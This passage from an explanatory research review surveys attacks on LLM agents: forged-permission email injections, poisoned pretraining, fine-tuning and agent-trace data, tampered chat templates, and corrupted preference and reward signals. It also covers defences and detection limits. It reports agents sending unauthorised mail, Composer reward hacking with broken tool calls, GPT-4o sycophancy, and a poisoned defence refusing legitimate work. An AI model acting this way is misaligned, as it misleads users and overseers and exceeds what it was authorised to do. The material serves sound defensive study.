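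They first gave the emails to two versions of Meta's PromptGuard and measured the AUROC, which is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random email with the claim than to a random email without it. The older version scored 0.43 and the newer one 0.59, while guessing would score 0.5. A classifier trained to spot claims of permission might do much better, since the emails differ in wording, but it still couldn't tell from the email which claims were true.

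The researchers then gave the emails to an assistant that could send mail. In some cases the user had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should have sent nothing. In others the user had authorised replies. The table gives the share of cases in which the assistant sent an email.

| Model | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, email claiming permission | Replies authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
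| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3–97.7% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7–99.8% |

SecAlign is the same Llama model with extra training against injection, yet it sent far more unauthorised mail than the original. False claims of permission explain little of the difference, because they raised the rate of unauthorised mail by only three or four percentage points in either model. Both models also often replied to neutral emails, even though the user had asked only for a summary.

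Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training may have suppressed responses to familiar injection patterns, or may have conflicted with a system prompt that sometimes allowed sending. They tested neither explanation. The system prompt also told the assistant not to ask the user before sending, which removed the easiest way to resolve any doubt.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled these fixed emails much better, sending unauthorised mail in only one of 150 cases (0.67%). The researchers then had a second copy of the model write new emails. This copy had the assistant's system prompt and received feedback after each attempt. In three runs of up to 15 emails per case, the attack success rate reached 96.7%. The first email was enough in 61.4% of cases. Most of the successful emails made the permission appear to come from the user. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding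 in 92.6% of cases against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4.

This experiment comes closest to the situation in the proof, because a reply might have been appropriate if the user really had given permission. But the assistant had no tool for searching the user's sent mail, where it would normally find a genuine message. With that tool, it could have told real permission from invented permission. The experiment therefore shows how easily an agent accepts invented permission when it can't check, but not how often a better-equipped agent would face a claim it can't verify.

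Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tried attacks that used persuasion without inventing any permission. These rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded in 79.0% of cases on GPT-5.2, but the attacking model sometimes broke the rule against inventing permission, so the researchers don't treat this as a firm measurement.

Agents also exceeded their permission when nobody was attacking them. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked the agent to do an internal task, which the user had authorised, and to message an outside contact, which the user had not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. The agents were guessing what the user wanted. When the researchers added an explicit statement from the user that external communication needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models.

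Seeing a user's normal requests first also helped, but less reliably. In another 300 scenarios, the user delegated one kind of task and the agent then received a request outside it. After the agent had seen one to ten legitimate requests, the share of improper requests it carried out fell from 29.9% to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 36.2% to 24.5% for GPT-5.4. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who shaped those early exchanges could widen the range of requests the agent treats as normal.

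### Ignoring text and processing it safely

In most tests, a model passes if it ignores suspicious text, even when the task needs that text. For example, a reviewer might tell readers to disregard all the other reviews of a product. A model summarising the reviews shouldn't follow that instruction, but if it is asked to translate them, it should include the instruction in the translation.

In June 2026, Hermon and colleagues introduced SecFid, a benchmark that separates ignoring text from processing it safely. Each of its 1,168 examples contains an inserted question. In one, the model must list the universities in a passage, and the inserted question is which state Stanford University is in. If the model answers "California", it has executed the question as an instruction. If it adds Stanford to the list, it has correctly processed the question as data. If it lists only the other universities,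 it has ignored the question. The security score is the share of examples in which the model doesn't execute the question, and the fidelity score is the share in which the model doesn't ignore the question.

Hermon and colleagues tested 48 combinations of models, defences and reasoning settings. None came close to a perfect score on both measures. The table includes the combinations at both ends of this frontier and three others.

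| Configuration | Security | Fidelity | Processed as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 47.8% | 96.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | 87.3% | 88.0% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning | 94.9% | 84.6% | 75.2% |

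The fidelity score is misleadingly high for models that obey attacks. A model that answers "California" and lists no universities has failed at its task, but its fidelity doesn't drop because it hasn't ignored the question. The last column is more informative. SecAlign made Llama 3.3 70B much more secure and raised the share of examples it processed as data from 57.1% to 70.1%. But it also raised the share of examples in which the model ignored the text from 3.5% to 29.0%, so the added security has a downside for users.

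Defences with similar security scores can work very differently. Llama 3.1 8B executed the inserted question in 574 examples when it had no defence. With SecAlign, it correctly processed 54.0% of these as data and ignored 36.6%. With DefensiveTokens, which puts a few special tokens in front of the input, it processed 26.8% as data and ignored 60.3%.

Unlike the refund email, these examples have a right answer that the model can work out from the task and the text. The indistinguishability proof therefore doesn't show that this trade-off is inevitable, and better training can reduce it. Hermon and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter SecAlign model further training that ranked processing text above ignoring it, and ignoring it above executing it. On document editing, a task left out of this training, the share of examples processed as data rose from 43.2% to 80.6%, while the share executed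 stayed around 1%.

All these security scores come from questions that Hermon and colleagues wrote in advance and didn't adapt to each model's answers. SecAlign would probably not keep its 99.3% score against an adaptive search like the one by Nasr and colleagues.

SecFid also includes 252 tasks in which the inserted text arrives in a tool's output. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never carried out the attacker's request, but their fidelity scores were only 53.2%, 72.6% and 67.1%. Leaving text out does less harm if the model tells the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored the inserted text in 118 tasks and acknowledged the attack each time. The larger SecAlign model ignored it in 172 tasks and gave no sign of this in 122 of them.

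Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found a similar problem when they asked assistants to summarise emails containing 4,300 human-written injections and flag anything suspicious. Neither Llama 3.3 70B nor SecAlign sent any unauthorised mail, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. SecAlign's users would therefore have been less likely to learn of an attack.

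## Poisoned training data and tampered model files

An injected command or a forged approval reaches the email assistant as text, so a filter can inspect it. An attacker can also corrupt the model's weights before anyone installs the model, making it likely to take a harmful action even when everything in its context is genuine.

### How corrupted examples end up in the weights

A language model learns by predicting text. At each position in a training document, it gives a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

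$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually comes next. Each document therefore makes its own wording a little more probable, whoever wrote it. If an attacker's documents make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, training reduces

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)$$

Suppose the attacker's documents link a trigger to some harmful behaviour, and the trigger almost never occurs in the clean documents. Nothing in the clean documents then contradicts the link, so the model can do well on both terms at once, and if it does, it has a backdoor. A developer who tests the model on ordinary tasks measures only the clean term and sees nothing wrong.

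Unlike a poisoned document that an agent retrieves, a poisoned training document isn't in the context when it causes harm. A filter on the agent's inputs can detect at most the trigger, and recognising the trigger as a threat requires knowing what this particular model learned to do in response. If the trigger is something users write anyway, the attacker doesn't need to put anything in the context.

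### Who can write to each kind of data

| Material | Where developers get it | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Crawls of the public web | Anyone who can publish or comment on a page the crawler visits |
| Fine-tuning examples | Contractors, vendors and public collections | The people who write or supply them |
| Agent traces (records of what an agent saw and did) | Vendors, or a "teacher" agent that the developer runs | The supplier, or anyone who controls a page or tool the teacher reads |
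| Finished model files | Public model hubs | Anyone who repackages and republishes a model |

People who rate a model's answers can also corrupt its training by giving dishonest ratings.

Pretraining data is the target that the most attackers can reach, but an outsider can't choose which text a developer keeps. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in a training set. The researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. When they replaced real comments with their own text in stored copies of those pages, 71.9% of it survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of that passed the filters of an open training pipeline. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted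 a few hundred documents in the final data would have to try hundreds of thousands of pages, which automated posting makes feasible. Advertisements didn't get through, because the text that crawlers save doesn't include their content.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, so they didn't measure how many comments moderators and spam filters would stop. They also tested only one pipeline, and commercial developers may filter more or less strictly.

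Fewer people can write to fine-tuning data than to pretraining data, but each example has more influence because the datasets are far smaller. Little research exists on how easily an attacker could infiltrate the contractors who produce fine-tuning data.

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) challenged the view that large models are fairly safe from poisoning because they train on so much text. Researchers used to express poisoning as a percentage of the training data, and even 0.1% of a large model's data is more text than most attackers could place. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models trained on proportionally more text,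 and each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and only 0.00016% for the largest. Its success depended on the number of poisoned documents in the training text. The clean documents probably did little to dilute their effect because the trigger didn't appear in the clean text.

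The implanted behaviour was very narrow, as the models only wrote gibberish when the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it right after pretraining using perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. In a smaller experiment, they made a model switch from English to German. Neither behaviour would help an attacker steal a user's mail. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

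The researchers also tested an attack closer to real harm by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to comply with dangerous requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But this attacker needs access to the fine-tuning data, which a stranger posting on the web doesn't have.

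### Harmful actions and survival through later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested what the earlier study had left open. They poisoned only the pretraining data and used clean data for every later stage: fine-tuning on examples, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The finished agent could run commands on its user's computer. The attacker wanted it to download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

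The backdoor survived. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries, when 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned.

| Parameters | Trigger occurs naturally in the user's request | Attacker must place the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

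The 4-billion-parameter model scored 92.0% with the natural trigger before preference training and reinforcement learning, which barely changed the score. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they did about as well as clean agents on ordinary tasks.

Counting the attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 tries makes it look more reliable than it is on a single run. If every prompt had the same chance of success on each try, a chance of about 8% would produce the 92.7%. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times, which is fair for an agent with many users.

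The number of documents is a larger caveat, because a poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the weaker kind of trigger, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, again counting 32 tries. So the claim that 250 documents can backdoor a model of any size holds for gibberish, up to 13 billion parameters. The published evidence suggests that a harmful action that has to survive later training requires many more documents.

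Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack succeeded more often in larger models. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for a different behaviour. They poisoned models of up to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over a rival without needing a trigger. At the highest poisoning rate and before fine-tuning, the largest model preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Ordinary fine-tuning shrank this gap from 19.0 percentage points to 2.6, but shrank the smallest model's gap only from 18.6 to 7.4.

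The trigger may account for the difference. Clean conversations can correct a general preference because they exercise it, but they don't contain the trigger phrase, so the model's response to that phrase goes uncorrected. Nobody has compared the two directly, and neither trend has been measured in models close to the size of current commercial ones.

Researchers had already found in 2024 that a backdoor can survive several forms of safety training. In their "sleeper agents" experiment, summarised in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), they trained models to write secure code normally and exploitable code when a particular cue appeared. The developers planted that backdoor themselves, whereas the attacker in Hu and colleagues' study could only add documents to the pretraining data.

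### Backdoors planted through agent traces

Developers often train a small agent to imitate the traces of a stronger one. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three ways an attacker might exploit this. The attacker could supply some of the traces, publish a base model that already has a backdoor, or control a web page or tool that the stronger agent reads while the developer records it. In each case, the attacker wants the trained agent to send private user data to an outside server when a trigger appears. The researchers tested the agents on simulated customer service and on web browsing.

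| What the attacker controls | Data leaked in customer service | Data leaked in web browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the traces | 97.1% of tasks with 100 poisoned traces | 99.1% with 454 |
| The base model, which the developer then fine-tunes on clean data | Over 90% | 100% |
| A page or tool that the stronger agent reads | 100% with 200 | 91.7% with 1,242 |

The effect had a sharp threshold. In customer service, 40 poisoned traces among about 4,000 clean ones had no effect, and 80 led to leaks in 1% of tasks. When 5% of the traces were poisoned, the leak rate was close to 100% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Because the number of clean traces stayed fixed, it is unclear from these figures whether the number of poisoned traces or their share matters.

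A developer would have had little reason to suspect the poisoned agents, which completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean traces and far more than the same models before training. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised one poisoned agent's task success from 35% to 45% but left its leak rate at almost exactly 100%. The reward depended only on finishing the task, which the agent could do while leaking data.

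The test of backdoored base models is less representative because a quarter or half of the examples used to create them were poisoned. It shows that a strong backdoor can survive clean fine-tuning, but a weaker one might not.

When the attacker controls a page, the attack starts as ordinary prompt injection. The stronger agent obeys an instruction on the page, the developer records what it did, and the smaller agent learns to do the same. The researchers then tested the smaller agent with the same instruction. Models without this training already obeyed it in 17% of customer-service tasks and 41% of web tasks, and training raised these rates to 100% and 92%. Poisoning therefore makes the model much more likely to obey the injected command, but the command is still in the context when the damage occurs, so a filter has a chance to catch it.

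*SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor in open-weight agents, whose weights anyone can download. The backdoor adds a hidden tool call that leaks data while the reply to the user stays the same. As Souly and colleagues also found, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the agent learned the backdoor. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent began to misbehave without the trigger, which would make the backdoor easier to detect.

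### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Screening a dataset works only if the harmful examples look different from the rest. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which the harmful examples look like ordinary data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. A teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for cats, continues lists of numbers. The researchers discard anything that isn't a correctly formatted number and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student then becomes more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

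Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when teacher and student came from the same model and failed between unrelated models. A simplified version of their theory shows why. Let the student start with weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher have weights $\theta_0+\delta$, where $\delta$ is the small change that gave it the trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about $J\delta$, where $J$ describes how the outputs change as the weights change. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

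$$\delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\,\delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So imitating the teacher on any material, including numbers, never moves the student away from the teacher's weights and usually moves it closer. If the student and teacher start from different weights, their outputs no longer differ by $J\delta$ and the argument fails.

A later paper, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), found that a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary, but that little of the preference transfers without one. The study varied the starting weights, training data and design of small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, with a median rise of 35 percentage points among those students. When both the starting weights and the order of the pretraining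 data differed, only 19% did, and their median rise was 0.8 points.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights $W_0$ and trains a small addition to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices, $r$ is their width and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. In their tests, a preference transferred only at certain widths, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One model named the target animal in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training, 13% with no system prompt, and 9% before any training. Tang and colleagues did transfer a preference while training all the weights, so the earlier paper's title is too strong. Still, an attacker could hardly rely on numbers to carry a trait.

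Ordinary prose transmits hidden preferences more effectively. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used a teacher model with a hidden preference for a country, religion or politician to answer everyday requests, then removed every answer that seemed to reveal the preference. Student models from other families still picked it up from the remaining answers. A filtering model given a full description of the attack, including its target, flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. After training on the data that passed this filter, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 56% of answers, compared with 50% when examples had been removed at random.

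Having another model reword every answer helped more than the paper's summary suggests. For one politician, it cut the rate at which GPT-4.1 Mini stated the planted preference from 78% to 24%, though the rate rose for the United Kingdom. The study is limited as evidence about agents because it tested a stated preference rather than an action, and most of its datasets were entirely poisoned. In a test with mixed data, success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This result is the reverse of the finding for triggered backdoors, and it fits the idea that clean data can counteract a general preference.

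### Model files altered after training

A developer who runs an open model usually downloads a file that someone else has compressed or repackaged. Whoever prepared it could have changed the weights, as in the backdoored base models above. Many developers also download LoRA adapters, which are smaller, separately trained additions to a model, and *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* cites work in which an adapter kept normal performance while carrying a backdoor. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang say an attacker could also tamper with the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

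The file also contains the chat template, a short program that arranges messages and role markers into the sequence the model reads. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who changes only the template and republishes the model. When a trigger appears in the conversation, the altered template adds a hidden instruction at the level of the system prompt. Across eighteen models, accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% with the trigger present, and changed by less than two percentage points on average without it.

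In a mock online shop, a browsing agent running on an altered file sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server in all four trials with the trigger, then completed the purchase as normal. It sent nothing in three trials without the trigger. On AgentDojo, the attack succeeded in 61% of cases for one model, 69% for another and 19% for a third. Spotlighting made no measurable difference, because it marks retrieved text and the hidden instruction isn't in that text. On a second benchmark, a protective prompt lowered the attack's success rate against one model from 83% to 36%, but the model then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

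An altered template counts as injecting an instruction under the definitions used for the other attacks, because the command ends up in the context. Filters miss it because they examine the user's message or the retrieved documents before the template adds its text. A filter that read the finished token sequence could detect it. A developer can also compare the template with the one the model's original maker published, which is far easier than inspecting billions of weights.

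All of these attacks were demonstrations by researchers. Fogel and colleagues cite one real vulnerability, from 2024, in a popular program for running models. It let a malicious template execute code on the user's machine. Isolating the template fixes that vulnerability but doesn't stop a template that only adds text. The altered files passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face, the largest hub for open models, which hosts about 1.8 million files in this format.

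### Detection and its measured limits

Developers can screen data before training. Boisvert and colleagues ran four safety classifiers over their poisoned traces. When the attacker had supplied the traces directly, none caught more than 8%, and one wrongly flagged half of the clean customer-service traces. The best result came in the web test where the attacker controlled a page, when one classifier caught 69% of the poisoned traces with no false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues argue that the 372 it missed would still be enough, since 225 had produced some leaks in another experiment. But 225 was the number at which that attack first worked at all, and they didn't retrain an agent on the filtered data, so the classifier may have helped more than they acknowledge.

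Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments from web pages or filtering them separately. They also tested rewriting documents with another model, which some developers already do. This removed the cruder kinds of poison but left about two thirds of the false claims.

Signatures and hashes can show that a file is the one its maker released. They would expose a template that a third party altered, but a model poisoned in pretraining would still have a valid signature. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) makes the general point that such records improve transparency but do not establish that a model behaves safely.

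Other methods examine the model itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner, which tries to reconstruct triggers, identified 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It did less well when the backdoor led to varied insecure code, and it may miss triggers that depend on context. The result for the 13 clean models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%, so it doesn't establish that the rate is low. A rate of 1% would mean 18,000 false alarms on a hub with 1.8 million files.

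*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method that looks for the trigger in a model's weights, without running the model. In two small models, a statistic calculated from the weights picked out part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. When Khilar trained eight models to evade the method, traces of the trigger remained in the weights, but the rule for selecting the top candidate no longer found it. The weight-based detector that Boisvert and colleagues tried caught every backdoored case, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all of the harmless web tasks. The data they had used to define normal behaviour differed too much from the agent's real work.

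Questioning a finished model can reveal a constant bias. When Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models directly about their preferences, a judging model found something odd in every evaluation, compared with 30% for a clean model. The same questions worked far less well when the bias appeared only after a trigger. Probes of hidden states do better in controlled experiments. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected, with an AUROC above 0.99, when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. It also cites a specialised form of retraining that weakened backdoors without knowledge of the trigger.

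Hu and colleagues consider checking an agent's actions more practical than trying to guarantee clean data, because a backdoored agent must still run a command or send a message to do harm. The checks have to cover tool calls, since the reply to the user may look normal. But they would miss a shopping agent trained to favour one brand, because buying that brand is a permitted action.

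## Corrupted feedback and reward signals

Poisoned documents and traces give a model bad text to imitate. Developers also train models on judgements of the models' output, such as a user's thumbs-up or the result of an automatic test. Someone who corrupts those judgements can change a model without writing any of the responses it learns from. For the email assistant, that person might be a user who rates its replies or a contractor the developer pays to compare them.

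### From a rating to a changed model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model generates two responses to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give the chosen response the higher score. The original model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm, often PPO, makes high-scoring responses more likely.

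If $y^+$ is the chosen response to prompt $x$ and $y^-$ the rejected one, the reward model $r$ learns by reducing

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between the scores into a probability. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same loss without a separate reward model. It takes as the score $\beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, which measures how much likelier the response has become since training began.

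Suppose the assistant drafts a correct reply A and a false reply B, and the reward model scores A 2 points higher, which implies an 88% chance that a person prefers A. A training step of size $\eta$ on the gap between the scores widens it by $0.12\eta$ if the rater picks A, and narrows it by $0.88\eta$ if the rater dishonestly picks B. The dishonest label changes the gap by about seven times as much because the correction is proportional to the probability the model gave to the reply the rater rejected.

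The two steps differ by exactly $\eta$ whatever the gap was. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove that for DPO in a simple class of models, flipping a label likewise shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, regardless of the current weights. They also show that the number of flips an attacker needs grows with how strongly the honest data pulls away from the attacker's target. In large neural networks, the gradient shift depends on the weights.

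One strong push doesn't determine the final preference, however. If many people rate the same two replies and a share $\varepsilon$ of them pick B, the pushes balance when $\sigma(\text{gap}) = 1-\varepsilon$. With 5% dishonest ratings, the gap settles at 2.9, so A stays well ahead. To reverse the preference, dishonest raters must supply most of the ratings for that comparison. This is plausible mainly for prompts that honest people rarely rate, such as those on an obscure subject or those containing a secret trigger.

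### Annotators who mislabel comparisons

The best-known early attack comes from *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), which simulated a dishonest annotator who writes some of the prompts and marks the more harmful response as better whenever a trigger is present. The paper used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Corrupting 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the total, was enough to mislead the smaller reward model. With the trigger present, it scored the safer response higher only 42.5% of the time, down from 73.3%, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't suffer.

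An attacker had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, more than 2,000, to carry the behaviour over from the reward model to the final model. Rando and Tramèr thought this might be impractical. A backdoor for a single harmful topic needed 3%. Both results assume that nobody checks the labels and that the developer uses the same prompts to train the reward model and the final model.

DPO lacks this buffer. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found that flipping 2% of the preference pairs made a 1.7-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests every time the trigger appeared. With PPO, flipping up to 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect. Rando and Tramèr's attack may have succeeded at 5% because they had also left poisoned examples in the earlier fine-tuning data, though they say it works without them. In Sanderson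 and colleagues' experiments on the larger models, the attack worked under PPO only when both the fine-tuning data and the reward model's data were poisoned.

*SAFER* (2025) cites even smaller shares, with 0.5% poisoned data for a DPO backdoor and 0.3% for attacks that chose which labels to flip. But these percentages depend heavily on what counts as success. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), two models trained with 10% poisoned pairs rated the attacker's response above the alternative in 98.7% and 99.6% of cases, but carried out the attack in only 30% and 7% of tests.

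The paper's suggested explanation is that DPO trains a relative preference. If the probability of the honest response falls from 60% to 0.05% while that of the attacker's response rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, the attacker's response becomes the more likely of the two, but the model still writes it only once in a thousand attempts. A test that makes a model choose between two given answers can therefore greatly exaggerate how often users would see the attacker's response.

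### Votes from ordinary users

Annotators are contractors whom a developer can vet. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether an ordinary user could also corrupt a model's training feedback, using only prompts and votes. The model writes every response, so the attacker can only reinforce responses it already produces at least occasionally. Hillel and colleagues simulated the attacker's votes, mixed them with ordinary feedback and trained 7-billion-parameter open models, mostly with KTO, a method that learns from single up or down votes. The table gives results for Zephyr, their main model.

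| What the votes favoured | Poisoned examples | Test | Poisoned answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two answers | 51–65% |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two answers | 80.7% |
| False financial news | 100, plus 10,000 clean | Choice of two answers | 73% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | 60% |
| False facts | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open-ended | 16% |

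Before training, the model chose the claim about the animal 5% of the time and the false news 34% of the time. The third row is the most worrying, because adding a hundred clean examples for each poisoned one did little to weaken the attack. That fits the calculation above, since ordinary feedback on unrelated prompts doesn't counteract the false claim.

The last row is the best guide to whether votes can change a model's answers for everyone. When users asked an open question, the false facts didn't appear until the attacker supplied thousands of examples. Even when the attacker's examples made up half the dataset, the false facts appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to induce, probably because the model could already produce the insecure pattern and training only had to make it more likely. Hillel and colleagues describe the results under DPO as comparable, but they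 report an effect of just 11% in the two-answer test and 5% in open answers. The study shows that votes can alter more than style, but it offers weak evidence that one user could plant a false fact in a commercial model.

### Rewards that a program checks

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace human preferences with a program that checks the final answer. Sanderson and colleagues point out that this removes the labels an attacker could flip, but an attacker can still poison the tasks. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 poisoned tasks, about 2% of the training set, without changing the checking program. When the trigger was present, five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters then gave harmful responses in 61% to 76% of tests, compared with 9% to 25% before training. Without the trigger, the models behaved about as safely as cleanly trained ones,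 and they did equally well on ordinary tasks.

The attack works because the checker examines only the answer and can reward a response that is harmful in other ways. A developer who takes tasks or training environments from a public collection therefore has to vet both those and the checker. Sharing the computation also exposes training to attack. Sanderson and colleagues cite a study in which untrusted machines generated the responses for a joint training run and were able to poison it.

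### Exploited rewards with no attacker

A model can also learn to exploit a reward that nobody has tampered with. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list this "reward hacking" alongside poisoned preference data, but the two need different remedies. Poisoning falsifies the reward signal, so the developer must control who can write to it. Reward hacking occurs when the signal is accurate but the developer chose the wrong thing to measure, and fixing it requires a better measure.

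Agents that learn from daily use can learn to exploit flaws in their reward signals. Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on how people respond to its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. At first, the training software discarded any example in which the agent made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. The engineers fixed both problems by changing how they calculated the reward.

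User feedback can distort a model's behaviour even when the votes are honest. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

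Automatic checkers make mistakes too. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes training in which the reward kept rising while correctness fell, and proves limits on detecting this from the checker's verdicts alone. Whether an attacker or a faulty checker corrupts the reward, the developer needs an independent measure of quality.

The two causes can also combine. Guo and colleagues' poisoned tasks exploit a real gap in an uncompromised checker. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) studies a defence that writes its own rules after each attack it detects. An attacker can launch a real attack, which the defence correctly identifies, and cause it to write a rule so broad that the agent refuses legitimate work.

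### What an outsider can influence

User reactions reach the training of commercial models, but usually less directly than in the experiment by Hillel and colleagues. OpenAI used votes as one reward among several. Meta gives much more detail about the models behind its social chat characters in *CharacterFlywheel*, by Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026). The main reward for these models came from trained annotators who compared responses. Before user conversations reached the annotators, software filtered them for safety and privacy, removed near-duplicates and limited any one character to 3% of the sample.

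Meta also trained models to predict users' reactions, including thumbs-up, but found the data too noisy even after extensive filtering. It used the thumbs-up predictor only to help select examples for fine-tuning. In this system, an outsider can supply a prompt, but an annotator decides which response is better. A user's vote can influence the model only through a predictor trained on many other people's votes.

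Other systems give user feedback more weight. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) took its primary reward from a model that predicts "Love" reactions. Over ten past updates, the predicted rate of these reactions correlated at 0.95 with the real rate. The paper still recommends separate checks for accuracy and safety, because the reactions mostly capture a positive tone. Cursor trains Composer on users' behaviour as well as their opinions, tracking whether they keep its edits and whether they send a dissatisfied follow-up. Cursor had earlier needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of its code-completion model and collect data for the next. Such short cycles leave people little time to inspect the feedback, although Cursor runs automated tests before every Composer release and each round uses billions of tokens from users.

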